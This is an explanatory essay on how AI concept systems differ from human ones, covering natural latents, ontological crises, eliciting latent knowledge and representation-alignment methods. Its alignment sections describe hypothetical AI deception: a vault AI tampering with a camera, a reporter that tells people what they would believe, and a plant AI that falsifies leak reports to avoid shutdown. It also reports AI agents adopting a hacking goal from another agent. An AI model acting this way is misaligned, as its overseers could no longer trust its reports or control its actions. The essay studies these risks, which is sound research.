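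The word "I" raises a different problem, because in a chatbot's output it could refer to the trained network, the program running in a data centre, the copy serving one user or a single conversation. If the chatbot says "our interaction will help me to improve", "me" can't mean the conversation, which will be over before any retraining. But if a user brings up a remark from another conversation and the chatbot denies having made it, the denial is reasonable only if "I" means the present conversation. Shanahan thinks we don't have to choose one meaning, because context usually settles it and sometimes we should accept the ambiguity. He deliberately leaves out systems with tools or with memory across conversations, which many people now use, and some details would differ for them.

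This "I" resembles "gavagai" because several things it could refer to are present whenever anyone uses the word. But unlike Quine's rabbits and rabbit stages, these candidates can soon be told apart, because the true answer to "Did you say that yesterday?" depends on which one is meant. A few more pronouns might resolve this difference in organisation, but the missing hour is a difference in access, and the model needs a clock to resolve it.

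### Natural latents

Unlike these arguments, *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) provides a test for whether a single concept can be translated, in a mathematically simple situation. Two agents, Alice and Bob, each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. They assign the same probabilities to certain observations but explain them with different latent variables. Wentworth and Lorell ask when Alice can guarantee that her latent variable is a function of Bob's, whichever one he uses, so that anyone who knows the value of his variable can work out the value of hers.

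Let *X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*n*</sub> be the observations and Λ a latent variable. The test has two conditions:

- *Mediation*: the observations are independent of one another given Λ, so *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub>, …, *X*<sub>*n*</sub> | Λ) = *P*(*X*<sub>1</sub> | Λ) × … × *P*(*X*<sub>*n*</sub> | Λ). To someone who already knows Λ, one observation gives no further information about the others.
- *Redundancy*: each observation on its own determines Λ, so Λ = *f*<sub>*i*</sub>(*X*<sub>*i*</sub>) for every *i*.

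A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. The temperature of a gas in a sealed container nearly meets them. You can estimate it from any reasonably large portion of the gas, and once you know it, the exact motion of the molecules in one portion gives you almost no information about the motion in a distant one.

The translation theorem concerns two observations and assumes that

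- Alice's and Bob's models give *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> the same joint distribution, and
- *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub> are independent given Λ<sub>A</sub> in Alice's model, and independent given Λ<sub>B</sub> in Bob's.

Under these assumptions, Alice can guarantee that Λ<sub>A</sub> is a function of Λ<sub>B</sub> if and only if Λ<sub>A</sub> is a natural latent over *X*<sub>1</sub> and *X*<sub>2</sub>.

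A natural latent is enough because Bob's variable has to account for everything the two observations have in common. Each observation determines Alice's variable, so that includes her variable, and Bob's must contain it. To see why a natural latent is also necessary, suppose Bob uses *X*<sub>1</sub> itself as his latent variable. The theorem allows this because once you know *X*<sub>1</sub>, it can't tell you anything more about *X*<sub>2</sub>. Alice's variable must then be a function of *X*<sub>1</sub>. Bob could equally use *X*<sub>2</sub>, so Alice's variable must be a function of *X*<sub>2</sub> as well.

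The guarantee holds in only one direction. Alice's variable may not determine Bob's, because Bob's may contain a great deal that Alice's doesn't. The two variables determine each other only if both are natural.

Real concepts rarely meet the conditions exactly, so Wentworth and Lorell also prove an approximate version. They measure uncertainty in bits, where 1 bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss and 0 bits is certainty. Let ε<sub>red</sub> be the largest average uncertainty about Alice's variable that remains after seeing any one of the observations. Let ε<sub>med</sub> measure how far the observations are from being independent given Bob's variable. Someone who knows Bob's variable is then uncertain about Alice's by at most

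ε<sub>med</sub> + 2ε<sub>red</sub>

bits on average.

### Three batches of coin tosses

Suppose a coin's bias, its probability of landing heads, is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.8. Someone tosses the coin 300 times, in three batches of 100. Alice's latent variable is the bias. It meets the mediation condition exactly, because if you know the bias, the results of one batch don't help you predict the others.

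The bias meets the redundancy condition almost exactly. A batch usually contains about 20 heads or about 80, and a coin with a bias of 0.2 gives 50 or more heads in only about one batch in 47 billion. So any single batch is enough to determine the bias, with an average uncertainty of about 0.00000000005 bits.

Bob has no concept of bias. His latent variable is the number of heads in the first batch. Given that number, the batches are also independent, apart from a minute error, because the number shows which kind of coin was tossed. Alice's concept is therefore easy to translate into Bob's terms, since the bias is 0.8 if his number is above 50 and 0.2 if it is below 50. Bob's concept can't be translated into Alice's terms. If she knows only that the bias is 0.8, she can tell that Bob's number is probably between 70 and 90, but not whether it is 79 or 83.

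Now suppose Alice's variable is the result of the first toss. The first batch determines it because it contains that toss. But the second and third batches reveal only the bias, and someone who knows the bias will still guess the toss wrong 20% of the time, an uncertainty of 0.72 bits. So the variable fails the redundancy condition. It fails mediation too, because a first toss of heads makes a bias of 0.8 likely but not certain, so the second batch still gives a lot of information about the third. If Bob's variable were the bias, he could explain all three batches but couldn't recover the first toss.

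The size of the batches also matters.

| Tosses in a batch | Average uncertainty about the bias after one batch |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 bits |
| 10 | 0.065 bits |
| 100 | 0.00000000005 bits |

Wentworth and Lorell assume that Alice and Bob can agree on how to divide up their observations. Whether a concept qualifies as a natural latent can depend on the division they choose. For example, a coin's bias is approximately a natural latent over batches of 100 tosses, but not over single tosses.

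Wentworth and Lorell work through a less tidy case, in which the coin's bias is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Someone tosses the coin in two batches of 1,000, and the concept to translate is whether a batch has more heads or more tails. The two batches occasionally disagree if the bias is close to 0.5, so seeing one batch leaves about 0.058 bits of uncertainty about whether the other has more heads or tails. By the theorem, the bias determines the concept to within about 0.12 bits.

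They present all this as an answer to a problem they trace to Quine, that two models can make the same predictions with entirely different internal structures. Their theorem limits how much those structures can differ, but it doesn't rule out some of Quine's examples. In *Pursuit of Truth*, he reinterprets the name of a cat, Tabitha, as a name for the whole universe apart from Tabitha, and adjusts every other term to match. A variable that records which cat is present determines one that records which universe-minus-a-cat is present, and vice versa, so they are equivalent under the theorem. That is good enough for most purposes, because a robot would bring you the same cat under either interpretation.

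### When the sensors differ

The theorem requires Alice and Bob to assign the same probabilities to the same observations. A person and an AI with different sensors don't have the same observations. People who have never used an ultraviolet camera can't say how likely a given ultraviolet pattern is. Identical sensors wouldn't guarantee agreement either, since a system that has learned from far more data may make different predictions. As Wentworth and Lorell state it, the theorem tolerates some error in mediation and redundancy but still requires the agents' predictions to be equal.

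However, the agents only need to agree about some of their observations. In the earlier example of objects on a table, agent A senses position and colour while agent B senses only position. Suppose that on Monday and again on Tuesday someone puts the same object on the left or right at random, then pushes it. Both agents observe where it was before and after each push. If the object is light, it changes sides on both days, and if it is heavy, it stays put on both. An agent can work out the weight from either day's observations, and once it knows the weight, one day's observations don't help it predict the other's. Weight is therefore an exact natural latent over observations that A and B share, and "light" and "heavy" will translate between them even though their senses differ.

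Colour doesn't translate at first, because it affects nothing that B observes. But if B gets the device that moves only red objects, two days of tests with it make colour a natural latent in the same way. A shared instrument can therefore restore the theorem's assumption if both agents agree on how it behaves.

Overlapping senses have the same effect. A household robot with cameras and microphones shares many observations with the people around it, whatever other sensors it has. If one agent has only a camera and another only sonar, a solid obstacle may still be recoverable from either signal, which is the kind of redundancy the theorem requires. But neither agent can learn from its own signal alone how the two signals correspond. Someone has to record both together, as the children who gained their sight apparently did when they looked at things they were holding.

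The theorem also assumes that each agent's latent variable accounts for all of the dependence between the observations. This may not hold for an agent with a narrow goal or little memory. Roberto, for example, needs no variable to explain why apples lie on the lawn on both Monday and Tuesday. Wentworth and Lorell still expect many kinds of agent to use natural latents, for two reasons. A natural latent is the smallest variable that accounts for all of the dependence, which should suit agents with limited capacity. It is also the largest variable that can be inferred from any single observation, which should suit agents that can't rely on any one input. This expectation is reasonable, but they don't prove it.

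A guarantee that one agent's concepts can be translated into another's means only that the necessary information is there. The agents still have to find out which words or internal variables correspond to which parts of the world.

### Pain and fairness

Many human concepts are harder to translate than temperature or bias, partly because it is unclear what the shared observations would be. Quine noted that a fisherman's "I just felt a nibble" reports an observation that each person can make individually but a group can't make together. "That hurts" is similar. Other people observe a wince, a limp or a complaint, and none of these alone determines whether someone is in pain, since people hide pain and actors imitate it. It is also doubtful that pain mediates between the shared observations, because an injury can make someone both bleed and limp whether or not it hurts.

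Combining observations may help, as it did with the tosses. We can learn more about someone's pain from a month of their behaviour than from a single wince, so pain might come close to being a natural latent over long enough periods. An AI that had never suffered an injury could then share enough of the concept to predict what people in pain will do and say. This would leave open whether the AI also grasped what pain feels like, which is the question Nagel raised about the bat.

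Fairness fails in another way. Suppose two people earn £90 between them for a job, and one worked twice as long while the other has a child to feed. The physical facts include how long each person worked and what each received, but one person will call equal shares fair and another will insist on £60 and £30. A variable for fairness would have to come from how people judge such cases. In a community with settled customs, any large sample of disputes might reveal the same standard, so "what these people call fair" would be close to a natural latent. In a divided community, or across several communities, different samples would reveal different standards. Alignment researchers disagree about whether human values are natural concepts in roughly this sense.

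A concept that fails the conditions may still translate, but it isn't guaranteed to for every possible Bob. The result of the first toss translates perfectly if Bob wrote it down. Similarly, representing what people call fair helps an AI trained on human writing predict what people will write, because they often argue about fairness. People would probably have to teach the concept to a system that had learned only from a chemical plant's sensors.

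## What a mismatch of concepts does to human goals and oversight

When people teach an AI system a concept such as fairness, the concept becomes part of the system's world model, and that model may change as the system learns. This can undermine *alignment*, the match between what an AI system pursues and what people intend or value. A goal that people defined in terms of the old model may mean something else in the new one. People may fail to notice the change, because they rely on the system's reports about things they can't check.

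### Carrying a goal over to a new model

An agent's goal can lose its meaning when the agent learns better physics, as de Blanc (2011) explains in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. He imagines an agent that knows classical physics and must keep a region of space at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to a quantum model that doesn't include atoms, its goal no longer refers to anything in the model. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*.

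He assumes that the goal is a *utility function*, which assigns each state in the agent's model a number for how desirable it is. To carry the function over, he uses a map φ from the new states to the old ones. For each new state *s*, the map gives the probability φ(*o* | *s*) that it corresponds to the old state *o*. The value of the new state is then

*U*<sub>new</sub>(*s*) = Σ<sub>*o*</sub> φ(*o* | *s*) *U*<sub>old</sub>(*o*).

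Suppose an agent's old model allows a door to be open, which is worth 1, or closed, which is worth 0. Its new model adds "ajar", which the map sends to open with probability 0.6 and to closed with probability 0.4. An ajar door is then worth 0.6, even though nobody chose that value.

The value an agent assigns to a door left ajar affects what it does. Suppose the door sticks, so that a hard push opens it fully half the time and otherwise makes it swing shut. If a fully open door is worth 1 and a shut door 0, pushing is worth 0.5 on average, so an agent that values an ajar door at more than 0.5 will leave it ajar. That suits an owner who wants to let the cat out, but not one who is waiting to bring in a sofa.

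De Blanc looks for a pair of maps between the old and new models, one in each direction, that lets each model simulate the other. If the agent converts a new state into old terms, predicts the effect of an action with the old model, and converts the result back, it should end up close to what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings. A computer then searches for the pair of maps with the smallest total error.

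He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right-hand end. The agent can move left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. The best maps from ten runs of the search matched the two ends almost perfectly, so the agent still wanted to stand at the right-hand end. The new middle position corresponded to each of the two old inner positions with a probability of about one half. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second position from the left, the middle position would have been worth about 0.5, much like the ajar door.

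The method works well for the right-hand end because the agent can recognise that position in both models. But the map depends only on how the states behave and what the agent sees in them. The owner with the cat and the owner with the sofa have identical doors, so the method would give them the same map and the same 0.6. To do better, the agent needs to know why someone wanted the door open, and neither model contains that information.

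De Blanc also treats the agent's sensors and motors as fixed, and lists replacing either as an open problem. His method compares the two models partly by how they predict the same sensor readings, so it can't directly compare a model built on camera images with one built on sonar. An agent with a new body would need some other way to carry its goals over.

A programmer could avoid the problem by defining the goal in terms of sensor readings, which keep their meaning when the model changes. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory, because the builders care about the world and the agent might manipulate the readings. An agent whose goal was to make its camera show an open door could hold up a photograph of one.

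### Diamonds, carbon-14 and chimpanzees

Alignment researchers use the term *ontology identification* for the wider problem of finding the things people care about inside an AI's model, even when the model changes. An article of the same name illustrates it with an agent with unlimited computing power that tries to make as much diamond as possible. The goal seems precise, since one can define diamond as carbon atoms that are each bound to four others.

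Suppose programmers who know about atoms but not nuclei build an agent to increase the amount of diamond in the world, and it can only consider worlds made of indivisible atoms. When it observes nuclear reactions, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. Its simplest available explanation is that a gigantic computer, itself made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and controlling what the agent's camera shows. The agent would then try to increase the amount of diamond in the outer world that contains this computer, and would ignore the diamonds we can see.

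A better agent would reinterpret carbon atoms as nuclei with six protons. It would then have to decide whether carbon-14, which has two more neutrons than ordinary carbon but forms the same bonds, counts as carbon. Physics can't settle this. A jeweller might reject a diamond made of carbon-14 because it is radioactive, while someone who only wants a hard drill bit might accept it. The article compares this to asking whether a chimpanzee is a person. If we redefine "person" in terms of brain regions and mental abilities, the new definition will include or exclude chimpanzees, so choosing it is partly a moral decision.

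The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to identify the programmers. If its definition of a programmer also depends on the old model, it faces the same problem. *Implications of automated ontology identification* raises a related puzzle. If translation requires an understanding of our values, but a system could learn the right translation from people's answers to factual questions alone, it is unclear where the information about our values came from.

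A realistic agent may have less trouble than the diamond maker, because it would probably keep several levels of description at once. Engineers think about wings when they design an aeroplane and about atoms when they choose an alloy, and learning about atoms didn't make them abandon the concept of a wing. The article suggests that an AI would work similarly, but says that nobody has proposed a formal theory of reasoning with such a layered model. According to the article, the problem will probably appear long before an AI discovers new physics, for instance when the AI finds a more efficient way to represent diamonds.

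*Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, a 2016 thesis from the University of Tartu, argues that ontology identification is many problems of differing difficulty. One group consists of changes in granularity. The ajar door belongs to this group because the new model only divides the old states more finely. A model with no doors at all would be a much harder case.

### A reporter that translates and a reporter that imitates us

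Instead of writing a utility function, people could ask the AI what is happening and judge for themselves. This requires the AI to answer honestly about things people can't observe. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) call the problem of getting such answers *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of an AI that controls the machinery of a vault protecting a diamond. The AI considers many sequences of actions, predicts what a camera would show after each, and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. Some of these sequences might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the video correctly in those cases, the AI must in some form have predicted the replacement or tampering too. The researchers therefore propose training a second network, the *reporter*, to answer questions using the AI's internal computations.

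The reporter could learn to answer in two ways. A *direct translator* converts the AI's concepts into human ones. If the AI's model records what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is in the vault. A *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from seeing the predicted video. They might answer "Is the diamond in the room?" as follows.

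| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief tapes a crooked photo over the lens, then takes the diamond | A crooked photo | No | No |
| A thief hacks the camera, then takes the diamond | The diamond | No | Yes |

People can label the first three cases correctly, so both reporters get a perfect score on them. The two reporters give different answers only in the case of the hacked camera, which people would label wrongly. If people included that case in the training data, the human simulator would score better because it would copy their mistake.

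Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to favour the direct translator, and find a possible failure for each. One idea is to have a person secretly tamper with the camera and then label the recording truthfully. This rules out a reporter that imitates an ordinary viewer, but not one that imitates a viewer careful enough to check for every trick a person could think of. Such a viewer would still miss tricks that depend on physics no human knows.

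Another idea is to penalise complicated reporters, since a human simulator has to contain a model of how people reason. But the size of the translation between the AI's concepts and ours depends on how different they are. Suppose a model of human reasoning takes 10 megabytes. The penalty favours the direct translator if the translation takes 1 megabyte, but the human simulator if the AI's concepts are so unlike ours that the translation takes 100 megabytes. A mismatch of concepts can therefore make honest reporting harder to learn than telling people what they would have believed.

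The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* discusses a later proposal to reward reporters whose answers change when the AI's internal state changes. A dishonest reporter could pass this test without describing the internal state, by using it as a source of randomness to choose among the stories that fit the video.

Christiano and colleagues hold methods to a very demanding standard. They reject a method if they can imagine any case that defeats it, because they want one that still works for AI far more capable than people. They don't claim that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator, and they say it isn't obvious which reporter training would find. They think the textbook mismatch, in which people think in terms of solid objects and the AI in terms of atoms, is not very likely. They worry most about cases where the AI's internal structures don't correspond to anything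 a person would recognise as a concept.

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, prove formal versions of the argument. They call an answer honest if it reports what the agent itself considers most probable. They assume that an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess, and that training produces an agent that earns the highest possible reward. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that the agent can learn to predict, the agent will always imitate the evaluator. If the evaluator makes mistakes only outside training, the agent may still imitate it, unless something in the training favours honest agents over others that do equally well.

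The second result rules out a guarantee of honesty, but it doesn't make dishonesty probable. Real training methods favour some solutions over others, and one of these methods might favour honest solutions. The theorems assume that people and the agent use the same variables, so the problem would exist even without a mismatch of concepts. Friedl and colleagues leave such a mismatch to later work, and ask what it would mean to answer honestly about something that has no counterpart in one's own model.

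Researchers are still looking for training that would favour honesty. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes giving a language model information during training about how reliable its evaluator is, then asking it, once deployed, to answer as if an ideal evaluator were judging it. This depends on the model generalising correctly from real evaluators to a hypothetical ideal one.

### The dispute over natural abstractions

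The seriousness of these problems depends on how much an AI's concepts will differ from ours. According to the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, many kinds of mind will arrive at the same high-level concepts because of how the world is structured. The theorem on natural latents gives conditions under which such a concept is sure to translate between minds, but it doesn't show how many human concepts meet those conditions.

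Wentworth (2024), in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, suggests that this hypothesis accounts for most of his disagreement with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In 2022 Yudkowsky had written that an AI's thoughts would be "utterly alien on a staggering scale". Wentworth considers what would follow if he were right and people built AI systems far more powerful than themselves:

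- People couldn't give the AI their values, because its ontology couldn't express them accurately.
- They couldn't rely on instructions either, because the AI would not represent what the words mean to us.
- Looking inside the AI would reveal only rough correlations with human concepts, which might fail in new situations.
- An AI that wanted to keep "humans" alive would be following its own version of the concept, and might replace us with something cheaper that fits it.

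Wentworth would find a 99% probability of doom reasonable in a world where most human concepts did not translate into an AI's. He gives roughly a 10–20% chance that Yudkowsky is basically right about this, but expects that most human concepts will translate. He admits his argument exaggerates by treating translation as impossible. The more realistic worry is that an accurate translation would be very long, so people would have to specify it with great precision.

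In his reply, Yudkowsky took a milder position than he had in 2022. He would not be surprised to find recognisable thoughts about electrons in an AI. He expects an AI's concepts of actions and of what things can be used for to differ more from ours, and its *reflective* concepts, which depend partly on how the thinker itself works, to differ most. "Easy to understand" is a reflective concept because it depends on how much effort the thinker needs to understand something. An AI that makes no effort in our sense might sort problems by which of seven methods work on them. Yudkowsky counts human values and *corrigibility*, an AI's willingness to let people correct it, as heavily reflective.

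If this is right, a different body has the most effect on the concepts that are most important for alignment. A robot that never tires and can be restored from a backup would have little reason to develop our concepts of exhaustion or fatal injury. It could still learn them as facts about people, just as people blind from birth learn the colour circle.

*Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* argues that an AI's concepts of everyday things like dogs and tables should stay recognisable, because once it can reliably pick them out, there may be no better way to classify them than by the features people use. Concepts in physics and mathematics are more likely to become alien, because people themselves keep replacing them with better ones. So are specialised concepts that an agent invents for a task, as people invented "pawn" for chess. This seems to conflict with Yudkowsky's example of the electron,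 but the two may apply at different times, since an AI that learns physics from textbooks will begin with the concept of an electron and could replace it later.

Some alignment researchers argue that even a matching concept may not mean the same thing in another mind, because a thought affects behaviour only in combination with other thoughts. If you know that a friend wants a cup of coffee, you can predict a lot about what she will do, because cups, kitchens and money have much the same role in her life as in yours. If engineers find a variable in a robot that is active exactly when a person is nearby, it might make the robot slow down, count a customer or predict interference. The engineers could find out which by watching the robot, but in a new situation the variable might combine with others in ways they have never seen.

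This argument is most convincing for agents that make open-ended plans, and weaker where fixed rules determine what counts as success. People can check a mathematical proof, for example, without knowing how its author thinks.

### Concepts learned from human records

Today's language models learn from what people have written, so they may inherit human concepts. One commenter on Wentworth's post cited Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet, in which researchers found an internal feature for the Golden Gate Bridge close to features for Alcatraz and San Francisco. The lead researcher on a similar OpenAI study warned against reading too much into such results. A feature in GPT-2 that seemed to stand for "stop" had turned out to respond mainly to phrases like "don't stop".

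Comparisons between networks also only partly support this reply, because the image and language models that Koepke and colleagues compared agreed mainly about broad similarities. That may be enough for conversation, but a goal can depend on finer distinctions, such as whether "open" includes "ajar". An agent that pursues the goal hard may seek out cases where its version of a concept differs from ours. For example, if it counts a door left ajar as open, and leaving it ajar takes less effort than opening it fully, the agent has a reason to leave every door ajar.

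An AI that continues to learn from its own experience may also revise the concepts it inherited from people. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* considers an AI that people have made safe in terms of its current concepts, but that later stops believing in human beings as a category. A translator that had worked until then could fail. Engineers might try to freeze the AI's ontology, but the essay notes that this could also limit what the AI can learn.

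Another commenter on Wentworth's post argued that an AI with a completely alien ontology would be less dangerous than it seems. If it couldn't understand what we want, it couldn't understand our science books either, and it would have to rediscover physics through slow experiments. This is a good argument against the most extreme version of Yudkowsky's view. But it assumes that an AI needs human concepts to use human knowledge, and an AI may be able to use that knowledge through prediction instead.

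### Predicting human judgements and pursuing them

An AI could predict what people will say without using their concepts. Wentworth imagines one that models the world, including people, as quantum fields. Nobody expects this to be practical, but such a system could sit an exam by working out which marks on the paper would lead the examiner to award a point. It could answer questions about fairness in the same way. Several commenters asked why its different concepts would then matter, since people could tell it to do whatever they would approve of.

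Predicting what people value is different from pursuing it. Suppose a chemical plant has a small leak, and the AI that runs the plant correctly predicts how the neighbours would react to three plans.

| Plan | Output, % of capacity | Would neighbours approve after reading the plant's reports? | Would they approve if they knew everything? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the leak | 90 | Yes | Yes |
| Leave the leak and report it | 100 | No | No |
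| Leave the leak and falsify the reports | 99 | Yes | No |

An AI that pursues only output will leave the leak unrepaired but report it. If the neighbours can close the plant, it will falsify the reports instead. An AI that seeks approval of its reports first and output second will also falsify them. Only an AI that seeks the approval of fully informed neighbours will repair the leak. All three systems make the same predictions, and each could pass an exam on what the neighbours care about.

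The AI that seeks approval of its reports resembles the human simulator, because both go by what people would conclude from the evidence they can see. To get the leak repaired, engineers would have to direct the AI toward what the neighbours would say if they knew everything. But the neighbours never know everything, so they can't give examples of that judgement where hidden facts would change it.

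Even the quantum system only has to predict the person checking its work while a real person is there. When nobody is checking, whether a person would accept the work becomes a hypothetical question, and the system may answer it with a stand-in that matched people's reactions during training. If the stand-in consists of alien concepts, it may depart from human judgement in ways that are hard to foresee. One commenter replied that a system able to simulate people could also simulate an absent one. That is true, but it shows only that the system has the necessary knowledge, not that training will make its goal depend on the simulation.

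If an alien AI could predict human judgements, that would be good evidence that it could know what we want, but much weaker evidence that it would want the same thing. Even the goal of informed approval assumes that there is a definite answer to what people would approve of, but people often act against the values they profess and may disagree with their neighbours.

### What each kind of divergence puts at risk

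A difference in access mainly threatens oversight. If the AI can tell that someone has hacked the camera and the AI's owners can't, they may approve a plan they would reject if they knew. More sensors help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to depend on them, because a capable AI might find ways to fool each new one. Having the data isn't always enough. Friedl and colleagues describe a drone that sends its operator everything it receives from its camera and its *LiDAR*, which measures distances with laser light. The operator can't interpret the LiDAR points, so the drone may know an object's shape much better than the operator does. Software that turns the points into a picture might help more here than another sensor.

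A difference in organisation threatens both the goal and people's ability to ask about it. It does the most damage in borderline cases, such as the ajar door and the carbon-14 diamond. Owners can test for these cases in advance, but only where they have thought of the distinction, and they would have to test again whenever the AI changed its model.

An AI can lack a concept because its priorities differ from ours. If neither the plant's output nor anything else the AI pursues depends on whether the neighbours are frightened, it may never learn to recognise fear. If it is taught the concept, it may use it only to predict complaints. A better translation wouldn't change that, because the AI's goal would still be output.

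### Conflict without misunderstanding

Shared concepts would leave a large part of alignment unsolved. Two people can agree that a door is open while only one of them wants it open. An AI that shared all our concepts would still have to act for someone, and people disagree about what it should do. Shared concepts can also make deception easier. A fraudster succeeds because he understands what his victims mean by "safe investment", and an AI that thought in human terms might find it easier to write a convincing false report.

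Some recent failures don't appear to involve alien concepts. *Math for AI safety* (2026) mentions an incident in July 2026 in which hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The goal came from another AI agent, not a human. People understand what it means to break into a website, so a better translation of concepts would not by itself have prevented the attack.

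Observers often struggle to tell whether an agent failed because of its world model or its goal. *Math for AI safety* gives the example of a pizza drone that flies to the wrong house. The drone might have the right goal and a mislabelled map, or a correct map and a different goal. To find out, observers could correct the map and see whether the drone changes course. This is much harder with a large network, where nobody knows which parts are the map. The paper therefore calls for mathematical definitions of goals and beliefs precise enough for people to measure both in an AI system, or to establish that it has neither.

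## Ways to connect different world models

Even if researchers could measure an AI system's concepts exactly, people would still need a way to handle the ones that differ from their own. They could retrain the AI to group things as people do, learn its concepts themselves, or build a translator between the two sets of concepts. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on systems that learned from human data.

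### Retraining a network on human similarities

If you show people pictures of a fox, a starfish and a cat and ask which is the odd one out, most choose the starfish. *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* (Lampinen and Greff, 2025) reports that most vision models choose the cat, because they rely more on superficial features like background colour and texture. The models and the people see the same pictures, so the difference is in how they organise what they see.

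Google DeepMind and its collaborators have a method for reducing it, which Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) describe in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. The obvious approach would be to train vision models on human answers. A dataset called THINGS has millions of odd-one-out judgements, but they cover only a few thousand images, so a large model soon overfits to those images and forgets many of its other skills. The researchers therefore worked in three steps:

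1. They took a large vision model and left its weights unchanged. On top of it they fitted a simple transformation, *x*′ = *Wx* + *b*, which moves the model's representations so that their similarities match human answers. A penalty keeps *W* close to a plain rescaling, so that close neighbours mostly stay close. The result is the *teacher*.
2. The teacher answered odd-one-out questions about a much larger collection of images, which no person had to judge. Each question used two images from one cluster and one from another.
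3. Other vision models, the *students*, trained on millions of these answers, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

The students learn how sure the teacher is as well as what it chooses. If *S*<sub>*ij*</sub> is the similarity of pictures *i* and *j*, the probability that they belong together and *k* is the odd one out is

exp(*S*<sub>*ij*</sub>/τ) / [exp(*S*<sub>*ij*</sub>/τ) + exp(*S*<sub>*ik*</sub>/τ) + exp(*S*<sub>*jk*</sub>/τ)],

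where a smaller τ makes the choice more decisive. Suppose τ is 1 and the teacher gives the fox and the cat a similarity of 2, and the other two pairs 0. It then picks the starfish with a probability of 79%. A student that gives the fox and the starfish a similarity of 1, and the other pairs 0, picks the cat with a probability of 58%. Training moves the student's three probabilities towards the teacher's.

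Muttenthaler and colleagues tested the students on new judgements from 473 people. Guessing would give 33%.

| What the question requires | Models before | Models after | One person compared with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparing broad categories | 36–57% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Fine distinctions within a category | 46–63% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Finding the edge of a category | 70–94% | Up to 93% | 89% |

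The retrained models can score higher than the last column because they predict the usual answer, while individual people often answer differently. They improved most on broad categories. For example, one of the original models placed lizards near plants and fruits with a similar colour or texture, but after retraining it placed them near other animals. The model that had been best at fine distinctions had the same score after retraining.

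The students also got better at learning a new category from a single labelled picture in 32 of 40 comparisons. This is less surprising given that the tests used categories people had chosen, such as breeds of pet. Retraining also made the models more similar to one another, so researchers comparing them might mistake the effect of a shared teacher for convergence on the structure of the world.

Muttenthaler and colleagues point out that their method ignores context, that people from different cultures may organise things differently, and that human judgement has flaws a machine need not copy. The main limit for an AI with other senses is that a person has to be able to judge the examples. Someone who listened to three slowed-down sonar recordings could pick an odd one out, but would be judging how they sound to people rather than which objects returned them. The method therefore doesn't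 address differences in what people and the AI can sense. Retraining might also make the AI worse at steering if its own way of sorting echoes helps it to steer.

### Matching two networks without a dictionary

A translator connects two systems' representations without changing either system. Engineers can easily build one if they can show both systems the same items and learn from the paired representations how the two sets correspond. In *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked whether they could build one without such pairs.

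They worked with *text embeddings*, vectors that represent passages of text, which search systems use to find passages with similar meanings. Their method, vec2vec, takes a million vectors from each of two embedding models. The vectors come from different passages, and nothing indicates which vectors in the two sets have similar meanings. Small networks convert each model's vectors into a common code and back out again. Training pushes them to satisfy four conditions:

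- Another network, which tries to tell translated vectors from genuine ones, should fail.
- A vector that goes into the common code and back to its own model should come out unchanged.
- So should a vector that goes to the other model and back.
- Vectors that were similar before translation should be similar afterwards.

In the test, a translated vector counted as correct if the closest of 8,192 candidate vectors was the other model's vector for the same passage. Across pairs of five text models, vec2vec's translations were correct 82–100% of the time. Three of the models derive from the same older network, so their vectors matched almost perfectly even without translation. But pairs that derive from different networks went from 0% correct without translation to 82–100% with it.

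A simpler method, *mini-vec2vec* (Dar, 2025), shows how this is possible. It groups each model's vectors into about 20 clusters and measures how similar the clusters within each model are to one another. Suppose each model has only three clusters. The first model's clusters contain passages about sport, cooking and medicine, but nobody knows what the second model's clusters, P, Q and R, are about.

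| First model | Similarity | Second model | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sport and medicine | 0.40 | Q and R | 0.41 |
| Cooking and medicine | 0.30 | P and Q | 0.32 |
| Sport and cooking | 0.10 | P and R | 0.12 |

The two most similar pairs in the first model both include medicine, and the two most similar pairs in the second both include Q, so Q is probably about medicine. Then R must be sport and P cooking. Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times, uses the results to fit a rotation from one set of vectors to the other, and refines it by repeatedly matching each vector with its nearest neighbours. This takes less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor, while vec2vec takes one to seven days on a graphics processor. Dar's method was right 96–100% of the time on the same pairs of models and gave nearly the same result on every run, whereas Jha and colleagues had to train vec2vec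 from several random starting points and keep the best result.

Both methods assume that the two models arrange things alike, and vec2vec does much worse when the arrangements are less similar. When Jha and colleagues moved from encyclopedia text to medical records, accuracy for pairs of models derived from different networks fell to between 1% and 60%. Accuracy ranged from 0% to 72% for translations to or from CLIP, which had learned from captioned pictures but received only text in this test.

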